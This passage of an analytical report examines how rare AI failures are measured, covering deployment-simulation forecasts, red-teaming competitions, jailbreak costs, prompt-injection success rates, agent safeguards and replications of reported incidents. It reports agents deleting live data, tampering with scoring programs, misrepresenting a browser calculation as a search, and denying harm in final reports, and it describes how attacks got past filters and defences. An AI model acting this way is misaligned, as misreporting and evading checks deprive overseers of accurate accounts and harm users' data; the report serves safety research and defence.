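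| Potential suicide planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |

With 800 million weekly users, these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The shares measure how often a dangerous situation arises, not how often the model handles it badly. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, the company writes detailed guides to such conversations and to good and bad answers, and uses them to track its models before and after release.

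Events this rare are hard to count. If a classifier caught every real case but wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary messages, it would produce ten false alarms for every message that showed signs of psychosis or mania. The published percentages therefore depend heavily on how well OpenAI's measurements exclude false alarms.

The messages appear to come disproportionately from certain users. If each user sent 20 messages a week and signs of psychosis or mania appeared at random in 0.01% of messages, about 0.2% of users would show them, almost three times the reported share. For suicide planning, the expected share would be 1.0%, nearly seven times the reported share. Some of this clustering could arise because a few people send far more messages than others. Even so, a safeguard that follows a user's whole conversation has more chances to detect the problem than one that checks each message separately.

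Bad answers in rare situations are also hard to find by random sampling. If a model mishandled 1% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania, that would be one message in a million overall. A random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten of these messages and probably no mishandled one. Developers therefore build tests from difficult conversations, but the failure rates on those tests don't describe ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* makes this point about its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance, which the company built around cases its existing models had not handled well.

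OpenAI has since developed a way to predict ordinary failure rates before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes having a new model respond in realistic conversation contexts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that these contexts come from real use, and that the share of simulated answers with a given fault is the forecast of that fault's rate after release. The model also gets few clues that it is being tested.

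The forecasts were fairly accurate. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a fault occurs in 10 of 100,000 cases, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were about tenfold. In 92% of cases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

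Developers without access to millions of private conversations can forecast failure rates from public ones, though less accurately. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compared failure rates on WildChat prompts with the rates in its own products. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude across failure categories, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Such predictions are useful for distinguishing a fault that affects one conversation in 100 from one that affects one in 100,000, but not for ranking faults of similar frequency.

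Average rates for known faults thus seem much easier to predict than the worst single request, even when both forecasts use WildChat prompts. The averages were also easier to check, because OpenAI applied the same measurement before and after release. But a fault that the measurement does not detect would be missing from both the forecast and the result.

Across the 1.3 million conversations, OpenAI found one new kind of misbehaviour. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. The sample is small compared with the product's use, so it could have missed other new kinds of failure. Even if all the conversations had tested one model, a kind of failure that never appeared in them could still affect up to about one conversation in 430,000. If each of 800 million users had one conversation a week, that would be as many as 1,800 failures a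 week.

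## What red-teaming campaigns find as effort grows

Random samples of conversations rarely contain unusual failures, so developers also pay people to look for them. Some of these red-teaming campaigns now involve hundreds of thousands of attempts and thousands of successes. One weakness can produce thousands of successes, and campaigns seldom report how many separate weaknesses they found, so these totals don't show whether more effort would keep finding new ones.

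### Four measures of yield

Testers can report a campaign's yield in four ways. Successes per attempt measure how often attacks work. Distinct failure modes per attempt give the discovery curve. Time to first success measures how many hours testers need, or how much money they spend, to break the product once. New modes after a fix are the failure modes that another round of testing finds once the developer has repaired everything found so far.

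The success rate can stay high while the discovery curve flattens. Suppose attackers can trigger 12 failure modes in the booking agent, and an attempt aimed at any one of them works 5% of the time. The testers aim 80% of their attempts at four familiar modes, 16% at another four and 4% at the last four, split evenly within each group.

| Attempts | Expected successes | Success rate | Expected distinct modes |
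|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 9.0 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 10.5 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 5% | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 12.0 |

The last 6,000 attempts add 300 successes but only about half a new failure mode on average. A reader who saw only the number of successes would think the search was as productive at the end as at the start.

The time to first success also doesn't show how many weaknesses a product has. If a product has one weakness that testers have a 10% chance of finding in any hour, they need about ten hours on average. If it has ten weaknesses, each with a 1% chance per hour, they also need about ten hours. Fixing the weakness they find makes the first product safe from this kind of attack, but testers would break the second again after about 11 more hours. Testers can tell the two products apart only by continuing to test after the fix.

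### Success rates in two public competitions

The company Gray Swan has run two large competitions in which members of the public tried to make AI agents misbehave in simulated workplaces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which Gray Swan held with the UK government's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the three-week Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. In that competition, an attack normally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

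| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the Injection Arena, 12.8% of submissions succeeded, and participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. The published average for the Challenge is 12.7% per session. The rate was 27.1% when the attacker planted instructions in outside material and 5.7% when the attacker typed to the agent directly. The similar overall rates don't mean that agents stayed equally vulnerable, because the models, scenarios and rules differed, and the rates depend on what counts as an attempt.

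In the Injection Arena, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. Dziemian and colleagues take this to show that even the more robust models remain vulnerable under sustained attack. Participants could also have produced a constant success rate by reusing attacks that worked, so the result doesn't show that they kept finding new weaknesses. The organisers removed exact duplicates but counted reworded copies as new successes. For several models, successes began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and started to reuse it. Scenarios also arrived in waves, and the new ones could have kept the success rate up even if the old ones were becoming harder to exploit.

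The number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded is closer to a count of distinct failures. Participants broke Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, with an overall success rate of 8.5%. They broke Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13, with a success rate of 0.5% over about 12,000 attempts. Opus 4.5 may still be vulnerable in the other 24. If attempts were spread evenly, each scenario had about 320, and 320 failed attempts rule out only success rates above about 0.9%.

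None of these rates describes a product in ordinary use. Participants in the Injection Arena could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for, which real attackers seldom do. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off the filters that some normally place around their models. Like the demonstrations in public incident records, the successful attacks are evidence of what a determined attacker can do, not of how much harm occurs.

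### Whether successes reduce to a few families

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in the Injection Arena into 27 strategies. A language model wrote more than 150,000 short descriptions of what participants had tried. An algorithm grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, another model reduced the clusters to a short list, and the researchers edited the result by hand. The same attempts therefore fall into 27 groups or nearly 1,000, depending on how far the clusters are merged.

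Knowing which of the 27 strategies an attack used does little to predict whether it worked. Attempts that used the most successful strategy worked 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. Roughly 600 of the 8,648 successful attempts used that strategy, so a perfect defence against it would have stopped at most about 7% of them. It would perhaps have stopped fewer, because the average attempt combined four strategies and the attacker could have relied on the others.

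Grouping attacks by wording gives a different result. The researchers saved 2,679 successful attacks as a benchmark, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios and found five, containing 117 attacks in total, or 4% of the benchmark. The largest group worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Reusable templates are thus dangerous, but most of the saved attacks were not copies of a template. The limit of nine would have hidden some of the repetition in the full data.

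Models often share weaknesses. When the researchers tried all the saved attacks on every model, the success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks that had originally broken Opus had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Opus. A developer who tests only with attacks that succeeded on a weak model may therefore overestimate how safe a stronger one is.

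A single setting can also be behind many successful attacks. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day bounty at the DEF CON hacking conference, where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, was supposed to catch harmful requests. While processing the reports, the organisers discovered that they had connected the two models more permissively than intended. When WildGuard detected a problem, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of sending a fixed refusal. Many of the 200 reports reflected this setting directly or indirectly. One change to the connection could have stopped many of these attacks, even though they might have looked varied when sorted by technique.

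A test by the non-profit FAR.AI shows that known families of attack still work on some models, but not that unknown families are rare. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that every weakness the test found in four leading models belonged to a known class of attack that already had a defence. This result seems to give the strongest support for a short list of families, but FAR.AI had built its testing tool by breaking existing attacks into parts and recombining them, so the tool was unlikely to find other kinds.

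### The rising cost of a first success

The best-known evidence that attacks are getting harder is how long testers take to first succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers looked for a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. They needed ten minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second. They used an already public attack on the first but had to develop a new one for the second.

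This comparison uses one search per system. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, with the same chance of success in every minute of work, the second search would have taken at least 40 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. The difference is probably real, although the institute chose which systems to compare. Even so, the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

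Progress has also been uneven. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI said that breaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their safeguards, and found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Application developers can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to attack, or that a model's strongest protections cover the harms that matter to their application.

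FAR.AI measures the same thing in dollars. It ran several hundred thousand prompts and estimated what an attacker using its tool would spend to find an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a given area, such as cyberattacks. For xAI's Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every area tested cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tool would cost more than $14,000.

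An attack takes much less effort to use once somebody has found it. The organisers of the Agent Red Teaming Challenge selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attempt per scenario broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attempts did so in nearly all scenarios for most models. The time to first success therefore reflects the effort of discovering an attack and is a poor guide to the effort of copying it later.

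### What attackers do after a fix

If each fix stops only the exact attack that testers reported, red teaming can go on forever without making the product much safer. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied a more efficient approach in *Rapid Response*. They took one example from each of several known families of attack, used a language model to generate many similar attacks, and trained a filter on the results. The filter reduced the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks like the examples and more than 15 for a set of attacks that differed from them.

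Later evidence also suggests that blocking whole families of attacks can work. UK AISI attributes the progress on biological misuse partly to faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks, along with better safety training and real-time monitoring. With the same tool, FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable attacks on the two weakest models in its test but none on the two strongest. Developers who invest enough seem able to largely block known families, even when these are recombined automatically.

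The opposing argument is that attackers adapt by moving to whatever a fix leaves open, so a test set collected before the fix makes the product look safer than it is. Suppose the booking agent's developer completely fixes the four familiar modes. If testers repeat their old mix of attempts, the success rate falls from 5% to 1%, an apparent improvement of 80%. If they instead aim every attempt at the eight remaining modes, the rate goes back to 5%. The fixes remove a third of the modes and would help against attackers who know only the familiar ones, but they would not reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt.

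This happens to published defences too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences against attackers who could adapt to them, including people in a competition that covered ten models and five defences. According to Dziemian and colleagues, such attacks easily got past defences with originally reported attack success rates of 0%. Those rates may have been correct for the attacks first tested, but they were a poor predictor of how the defences would perform against new ones.

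The Injection Arena's saved attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some had been developed against the older model, but the limit of nine per scenario means that these made up at most 14% of the set, too few to explain the whole difference. The newer model therefore does seem to resist old attacks better. But nobody in the competition had attacked Gemini 3 Pro directly, and people who could adjust their attacks to it might succeed much more often.

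Fixes still help when attackers adapt. In UK AISI's comparison, experts needed hours to develop a new attack on the second system, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Many attackers will give up or choose an easier target. Whether that is enough depends on what the best-prepared attacker could gain. A shop's chatbot may be safe once attacks on it take more effort than the discounts are worth, but an agent that can transfer large sums is worth many hours of an expert's time.

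### How results depend on the testers

A few people produce a large share of the findings. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the Injection Arena's results. One person contributed all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical attacks, and each of the next three groups, ranked by number of scenarios, also came from a single person. Without the person behind the largest group, the competition might have missed a template that worked in 21 scenarios. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

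At DEF CON, a security engineer earned $2,350 of the $7,400 that the organisers paid out, or 32%. Like most participants, the engineer concentrated on getting harmful requests past the WildGuard filter. Another participant, with a background in policy research and in testing neural networks, instead checked whether OLMo would give legal advice, which its documentation seemed to allow. OLMo readily did, and the advice was sometimes wrong or invented. More attempts to get past the filter would not have uncovered this problem, because the filter was meant to block harmful requests and the question was harmless. McGregor and colleagues changed the documentation to rule out legal advice, which warns users but doesn't stop the model from giving it.

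A developer may therefore do better to recruit different kinds of testers than to pay the same ones for more hours, as Maillart and colleagues found for conventional bug bounties. Including people who aren't trying to attack the product would be especially useful, since most of the recorded harm from agents in real use involved no attacker.

Prizes also affect what testers find. The DEF CON organisers at first paid $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants could mass-produce single examples of attacks on the filter, so the organisers stopped paying for them after the first day. The most common reason for rejecting a report was that it gave another example of a known failure mode. This is weak evidence that the testers were already repeating themselves, but 200 reports from one weekend can't show how many modes were left to find.

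The competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and others could win the money by finding a shorter one. This rewarded improving attacks that already worked. A competition designed to measure discovery would pay much more for the first example of a new failure mode than for the hundredth example of a known one.

Automated testers also tend to repeat themselves. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a search that had to cover six categories of failure and avoid repeating similar prompts. Without the requirement for variety, the search tended to produce versions of one template. With it, the search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 12 for human experts and 23 for an earlier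 automated method with the same number of queries. The comparison with humans is not clear-cut, because the study limited queries rather than hours, and experts may spend much longer thinking about each query.

### The missing discovery curve

Arbuzov and colleagues noted in May 2026 that no discovery curve existed for LLM errors, and none of the campaigns described here provides one for a deployed LLM application. The Injection Arena's curves count successes rather than distinct vulnerabilities. Wei and colleagues come closer, reporting that their search kept finding new vulnerabilities after other methods had levelled off, but they tested a model without the tools, data and permissions of a real product. As with fuzzers, a flat curve may mean only that one search method has stopped finding new failures, not that few remain.

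Microsoft may have the records to plot findings against effort. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* describes a 2025 paper about 80 red-teaming operations since 2021. The products were apps and features (45%), models (24%), plugins (16%) and AI assistants that Microsoft calls copilots (15%). These percentages describe only the products tested and don't show what the team found. Even a full list of findings would cover 100 different products, so it could keep growing simply because the team moved on to new ones.

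Without a discovery curve, several common claims about diminishing returns have little direct support. One is the estimate that finding five more failure modes takes about 15 times as many failures, which assumes a logarithmic curve. Arbuzov and colleagues use the same curve to argue that general training of leading models brings diminishing gains in reliability, because the remaining failures take more and more effort to find. That may be true, but the argument is only as well supported as the curve. The opposite claim, that new kinds of failure will keep appearing at the same rate, is no better supported. A steady stream of successful attacks is compatible with either claim.

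A developer could measure the curve for one product, but would have to keep the model, prompts, tools and data unchanged during the test and record every attempt, including failures, with the tester's name. The most useful rule for deciding whether two successes belong to the same failure mode is whether one fix stops both, which the developer can check by applying the fix to a copy of the product and repeating the attacks. Each attack needs several repeats, because saved attacks from the Injection Arena often failed the second time, even on the model they had originally broken. If an attack works half the time without the fix, it would still fail five times in a row about 3% of the time.

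The shape of the curve also depends on the order of the results. A tester who finds a weakness may submit 50 variants of it before trying anything else, which flattens the curve for a while before it steepens again. The team can avoid this by adding testers to the curve in random order and averaging over many orders. If the tenth tester still adds nearly as many new failure modes as the second, the team needs more testers. If the tenth adds almost none, the team should bring in someone with a different background before concluding that the search is nearly complete.

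The required sample is large but feasible. With 8,648 successes, the number in the Injection Arena, the general error margin for the chance that the next success is of a new kind would be about five percentage points. The real uncertainty would be greater, because that calculation assumes independent attempts and people share and reuse attacks. The team would also have to repeat the exercise after fixing what it found, with testers who know about the fixes and can change their approach.

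## Whether a few design practices remove most failures

Fixing one weakness leaves attackers free to use another, but a design practice may prevent a whole class of failures. Computer security has two well-known precedents. Google changed the programming languages it uses for new Android code, and the Australian government made four security practices mandatory for its agencies.

### How Android reduced a whole class of bugs

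Memory-safety bugs let a program read or write memory it should not touch, such as the space beyond the end of a list. Programmers have to avoid these bugs themselves in C and C++, while languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of them automatically. Around 2019, the Android team began moving new development to the safer languages. Google (2024) reports that memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the share for 2025 below 20%.

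The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell along with their share, despite a slight rise in 2023, so the share did not fall only because other kinds became more common. Google had counted 27 by September 2024 and expected 36 for the whole year. If the number of other vulnerabilities had stayed constant, a fall from 76% to 24% would mean a tenth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities and 68% fewer vulnerabilities overall. The reduction in harm could be larger than the reduction in vulnerabilities, because Google describes memory-safety bugs as more severe than others and more attractive to attackers.

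Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. As code ages, people find and fix its vulnerabilities, and Google's model assumes that the number left falls exponentially. If vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, five-year-old code has e^(−5/2.5) of its original vulnerabilities, or about one in 7.4. Most vulnerabilities are therefore in new or recently changed code, and changing the language of new code prevents most of them.

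The new languages may not explain all of the improvement in this before-and-after comparison, because the Android team was also making its C and C++ code safer in other ways. The evidence on the languages themselves is stronger. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, which the team fixed before release, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. One vulnerability is too few to estimate a precise rate for Rust, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. Part of that gap may exist because people have had much longer to search the older code.

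Android's success depended on memory-safety bugs making up most of its vulnerabilities and on the existence of a practice that could prevent nearly all of them. As the practice succeeded, these bugs fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, so further large gains would have to come from something else.

### What Australia's 85% counts

The four Australian practices are allowing only approved programs to run, patching applications, patching operating systems and restricting administrator accounts. In *‘Top 4’ strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions*, the Australian Signals Directorate assesses that they will mitigate at least 85% of the intrusion techniques its operations centre responds to. This is a share of techniques, not of intrusions or the damage from them.

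The difference matters because one intrusion usually combines several techniques. If an intrusion needs three techniques in a row and the four practices have an independent 85% chance of blocking each one, about 0.3% of intrusions would succeed. But an attacker who can choose techniques might pick all three from the 15% that the practices don't block, and the practices would not stop that intrusion.

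The 85% is also an expert assessment, not the result of a trial that compared agencies with and without the four practices. The Defence Signals Directorate (2012), as the agency was then called, based its longer list of strategies on its experience responding to serious incidents and testing government agencies' security. This experience is relevant, but it concerns targeted attacks on one government's networks.

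iTnews' *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies* describes how the agency later doubled the four practices to eight when it widened its advice beyond targeted intrusions. Even a short list has proved difficult to carry out. According to Insurance Business' *Australia’s cyber posture shows progress*, only 22% of Australian government entities met an intermediate standard, Maturity Level 2, across all eight practices in 2025. The figure was 25% in 2023, but the agency tightened the standard that November, so the drop does not necessarily mean security got worse.

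### How the main practices for agents work

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires, which is why the booking agent couldn't delete its database. Least privilege reduces the damage from a misunderstanding, a hidden instruction or a bug without anyone having to predict the mistake.

The same idea applies to production credentials, the passwords and keys for the live system, which the developer stores in an account that the agent can't use. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit deletion as a project whose tests and live site shared one database. An agent that ran the tests to check its work erased 1,206 live records. Without access to the live database, the same command would have been harmless.

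A confirmation step pauses the agent before a high-impact action, such as a payment or a deletion, and asks a person to approve it. The step works only if that person can recognise a bad action. Someone approving a payment has a reasonable chance of noticing a mistake if the prompt shows the amount, recipient and currency, but not if it shows only "continue?"

Data-flow tracking labels each piece of data with its source and checks the labels before the agent acts. If the agent tries to send customer records to an address taken from an incoming email, the program blocks the action, even if neither the agent nor the program recognises the email as an attack.

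Approval by content hash protects against tools that change after a user has approved them. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any edit to the text produces a different code. The program stores the hash of a tool's description when the user approves the tool, then checks it at every call. In a reconstruction of one such incident, agents caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions when approval was tied to the tool's name and in none of 16 when it was tied to the hash.

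Several designs from 2025 build such limits into the agent's structure to resist prompt injection. In CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from emails or web pages. Ordinary code tracks where each value came from. Progent restricts each tool call with a set of rules.

These designs trade flexibility for protection. An agent that fixes its plan before reading a customer's email can safely copy a date from it, but will struggle with the instruction "do whatever this email asks". An agent that can only choose from a fixed list of actions is even harder to hijack, but it can't handle a request that its developer didn't foresee. These limits matter little for a product with a narrow task, but much more for a general assistant.

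Warnings at the moment of action instead leave the decision to the model. When a tool returns a result, the program adds a note about the danger of the next step. For the shared database, it might add that running the tests will delete live records.

### Rebuilding reported incidents

Wang and colleagues tested these practices in ROGUE-AI, the project that also produced their catalogue of incidents. They used AI agents to turn 96 incidents into 108 offline experiments, which they call replications. Each replication has an incident version, which contains the hazard that the original report blamed, and nearly all have a matched control without it. In the control for the Replit incident, for example, the tests use a temporary database. The effect of a hazard is

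P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

Ordinary code checks afterwards whether files, money or data have gone where they should not. The agents' own reports would be unreliable, because Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek ran each version three times. They caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. The difference was statistically significant in 32 replications. Another 23 produced harm too rarely for a firm conclusion, and two had no usable control. None of the models caused harm in the remaining 51.

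Wang and colleagues retried those 51 with older or weaker models and, where necessary, revised the replication. This reproduced the harm in another 39, bringing the total to 96 of 108, or 89%, which is evidence that most of the reported incidents could happen with some model. The main runs, which used five current models, reproduced the harm in 57 of 108, or 53%.

Each replication's results seem fairly stable. When Wang and colleagues ran 15 of the replications another 30 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, exactly the same ones caused harm as before. They also ran ten replications of destructive actions in two commercial coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, close to the 3 and 4 of 30 for the same models in the simulated setup.

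The replications may differ from the original incidents because public reports often leave out the system prompt or the conversation before the mistake, and the builders had to fill the gaps. When another model independently rebuilt 11 incidents, only six of its versions matched the first versions on whether the incident would recur. The harm rates therefore describe the reconstructions, and the rates in real products may be higher or lower.

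### How well the safeguards worked

In 62 of the replications, Wang and colleagues tested safeguards taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. Harm fell to between 1% and 7% of sessions, depending on the model. For 25 replications, they also built adaptive variants, in which the attack or hazard changes to get around the safeguard. The table adds up the results for the five models.

| Kind of safeguard | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions with adaptive variants |
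|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls, such as permissions and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The checks on tool calls worked well until the variants changed the form of the action. One check blocked the web addresses that a site's rules listed as off limits, but when the same data appeared at an unlisted address, GPT-5.6 Luna fetched it in all three sessions. Another check searched outgoing messages for account balances but let them through when they were in an attachment. These checks are more like a filter for known attacks than a limit on permissions, although the table counts both in the same row.

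These results are good evidence that safeguards outside the model can prevent repeats of known incidents. They are weaker evidence that a short list of safeguards would work for every application, because each safeguard was derived from the same incident it was tested on. A spending cap that prevents one bad payment and a blocked file path that prevents one deletion both count as checks on tool calls, but a developer would have to build and maintain them separately.

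The comparison with 18% to 33% also probably overstates the benefit. Those rates cover all 108 replications, while the safeguard results cover only 62 and do not include the rate without a safeguard for those 62. Current models may rarely cause harm in some of the 62 even without a safeguard, so a safeguard that did nothing would still appear to succeed in those cases.

The perfect scores for confirmation and data-flow tracking are based on few distinct cases. Each model completed 27 sessions with confirmation, but these covered only nine tests, with three sessions each. If the sessions were independent, zero harmful sessions in 135 would put the upper limit on the harm rate at about 2%. Because they repeat the same few situations, the uncertainty is larger.

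Confirmation was also tested with an unusually reliable reviewer, a simulated user that approved only actions the task had asked for and never got tired or distracted. A real person who has approved 50 harmless actions may approve the next one without reading it. No adaptive variant tried to disguise a harmful action as a harmless one, though an attacker would probably do this to get past a confirmation step.

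The effect of confirmation on useful work is unclear because the tasks run with it differed from those run without a safeguard. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 94 of 234 tasks (40%) without a safeguard but 7 of 27 (26%) with confirmation, either because it stopped to wait or because the user refused a necessary step. With so few tasks, that difference could easily be chance. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without a safeguard. With data-flow tracking, Luna completed 18 of 27 (67%).

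### When a warning changes the agent's decision

A warning can work very well if it explains what will go wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this on seven to eleven replications per model, changing one element at a time. They chose replications where the model had caused harm in at least two of the three main sessions.

| Change | Share of sessions with harm, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
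| Neutral note of the same length as the full warning | 83–98% |
| Note with the fact but not its consequence | 58–82% |
| User's message repeats an existing rule | 67–80% |
| Project contains a safe way to do the task | 67–100% |
| Task names that safe way | 17–60% |
| Note with the fact and its consequence | 3–62% |

The full warning had its largest effect on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which then caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions. The neutral note rules out that any extra text makes an agent more careful. Repeating a rule had comparatively little effect, perhaps because an agent that doesn't realise the tests will erase a database has no reason to think a rule against changing data applies.

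The warning's success depends on somebody knowing about the hazard beforehand. In the experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote each warning after identifying the hazard. A developer could generate some warnings automatically, for example whenever a command would use the live database, but can't write a specific warning about an unknown danger. Warnings therefore prevent repeats of known accidents better than they prevent new ones.

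Some models also took harmful steps despite having good information. In a separate analysis of 208 harmful sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept choosing the harmful step in 22 of its 49 sessions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of its 49, even with a clear warning immediately before the step. For these models, a limit outside the model would be more dependable than a warning.

### What a fix for one root cause can cover

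Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in harm comes from the situation and how much from the model. Differences between replications explain 75% of the variance, differences between root causes 18%, and differences between models 2%. Each replication belongs to at least one root cause, so the 18% is presumably part of the 75%. If so, differences between replications with the same cause account for about 57% of the variance.

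The root cause is therefore a poor predictor of how often an agent will fail in a particular situation. Average failure rates still differ between causes, and some causes depend on the model much more than others.

| Root cause | Replications | Harm rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or changed tool | 13 | 49–73% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29–44% |
| Goal overreach | 9 | 21–45% |
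| Wrong target | 10 | 17–21% |
| Untrusted instruction | 43 | 0–28% |
| Instruction disregard | 8 | 0–30% |

A defence that searches for hidden instructions could help in the 43 replications with untrusted instructions. It would find nothing in the 48 replications without an attacker, where harm occurred in 20% to 31% of sessions. It would also prevent little additional harm in some products, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with untrusted instructions. In twelve replications of published prompt injection attacks on commercial products, the five models together caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions.

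The variance result measures how often agents cause harm before a fix, not how much of that harm the fix removes, so it does not mean that fixes aimed at root causes fail. Suppose an agent causes harm in every session with one shared database and in one session out of ten with another. Removing the agent's access to live data would prevent all the harm in both cases, despite the different rates.

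The result is a better reason to doubt fixes that rely on the model's judgement. In repeated runs, GPT-5.6 Luna never deleted the data in the Replit replication, but it lost files in 28 of 30 attempts to reorganise documents that existed only as placeholders on the computer. The placeholder copies looked valid, so the agent deleted the originals. Training a model to treat databases carefully might not help in this case. A developer who tests a fix should therefore try it in several situations with the same root cause, not just the one that prompted it.

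### Why the choice of model can matter more

A test from December 2026 suggests that replacing the model can matter more than one would expect from models' 2% share. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates across 20 models ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal notes that the confidence intervals are wide, at 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but that range is small beside the gap between the best and worst models.

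Part of the contrast comes from the models chosen, because the share of variance that lies between models depends heavily on which models are in the sample. The five in ROGUE-AI have average harm rates of 18%, 19%, 25%, 31% and 33%. The variance of these averages is about 0.0037, which is 2% of the variance of individual sessions (about 0.19), each of which either causes harm or doesn't. The same calculation for only the best and worst models in Gray Swan's test gives 44%. The figure for all 20 would be lower, because most of them lie in between.

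Newer models may also do better on the replications. Wang and colleagues tested a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of them. It caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same 63. The 2% therefore doesn't show that model improvements are unimportant.

The two tests also measure different behaviour. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if, for example, it tampers with the program that scores its work or crosses a boundary to finish a task. Developers can train a model to cheat less often. In many ROGUE-AI sessions, the agent was trying to do the job properly and never saw the hazard, so a stronger tendency to follow the rules might not have helped.

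The difference isn't absolute. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This seems to closely resemble an accident in ROGUE-AI, and a more careful model might avoid it by checking who uses a file before deleting it.

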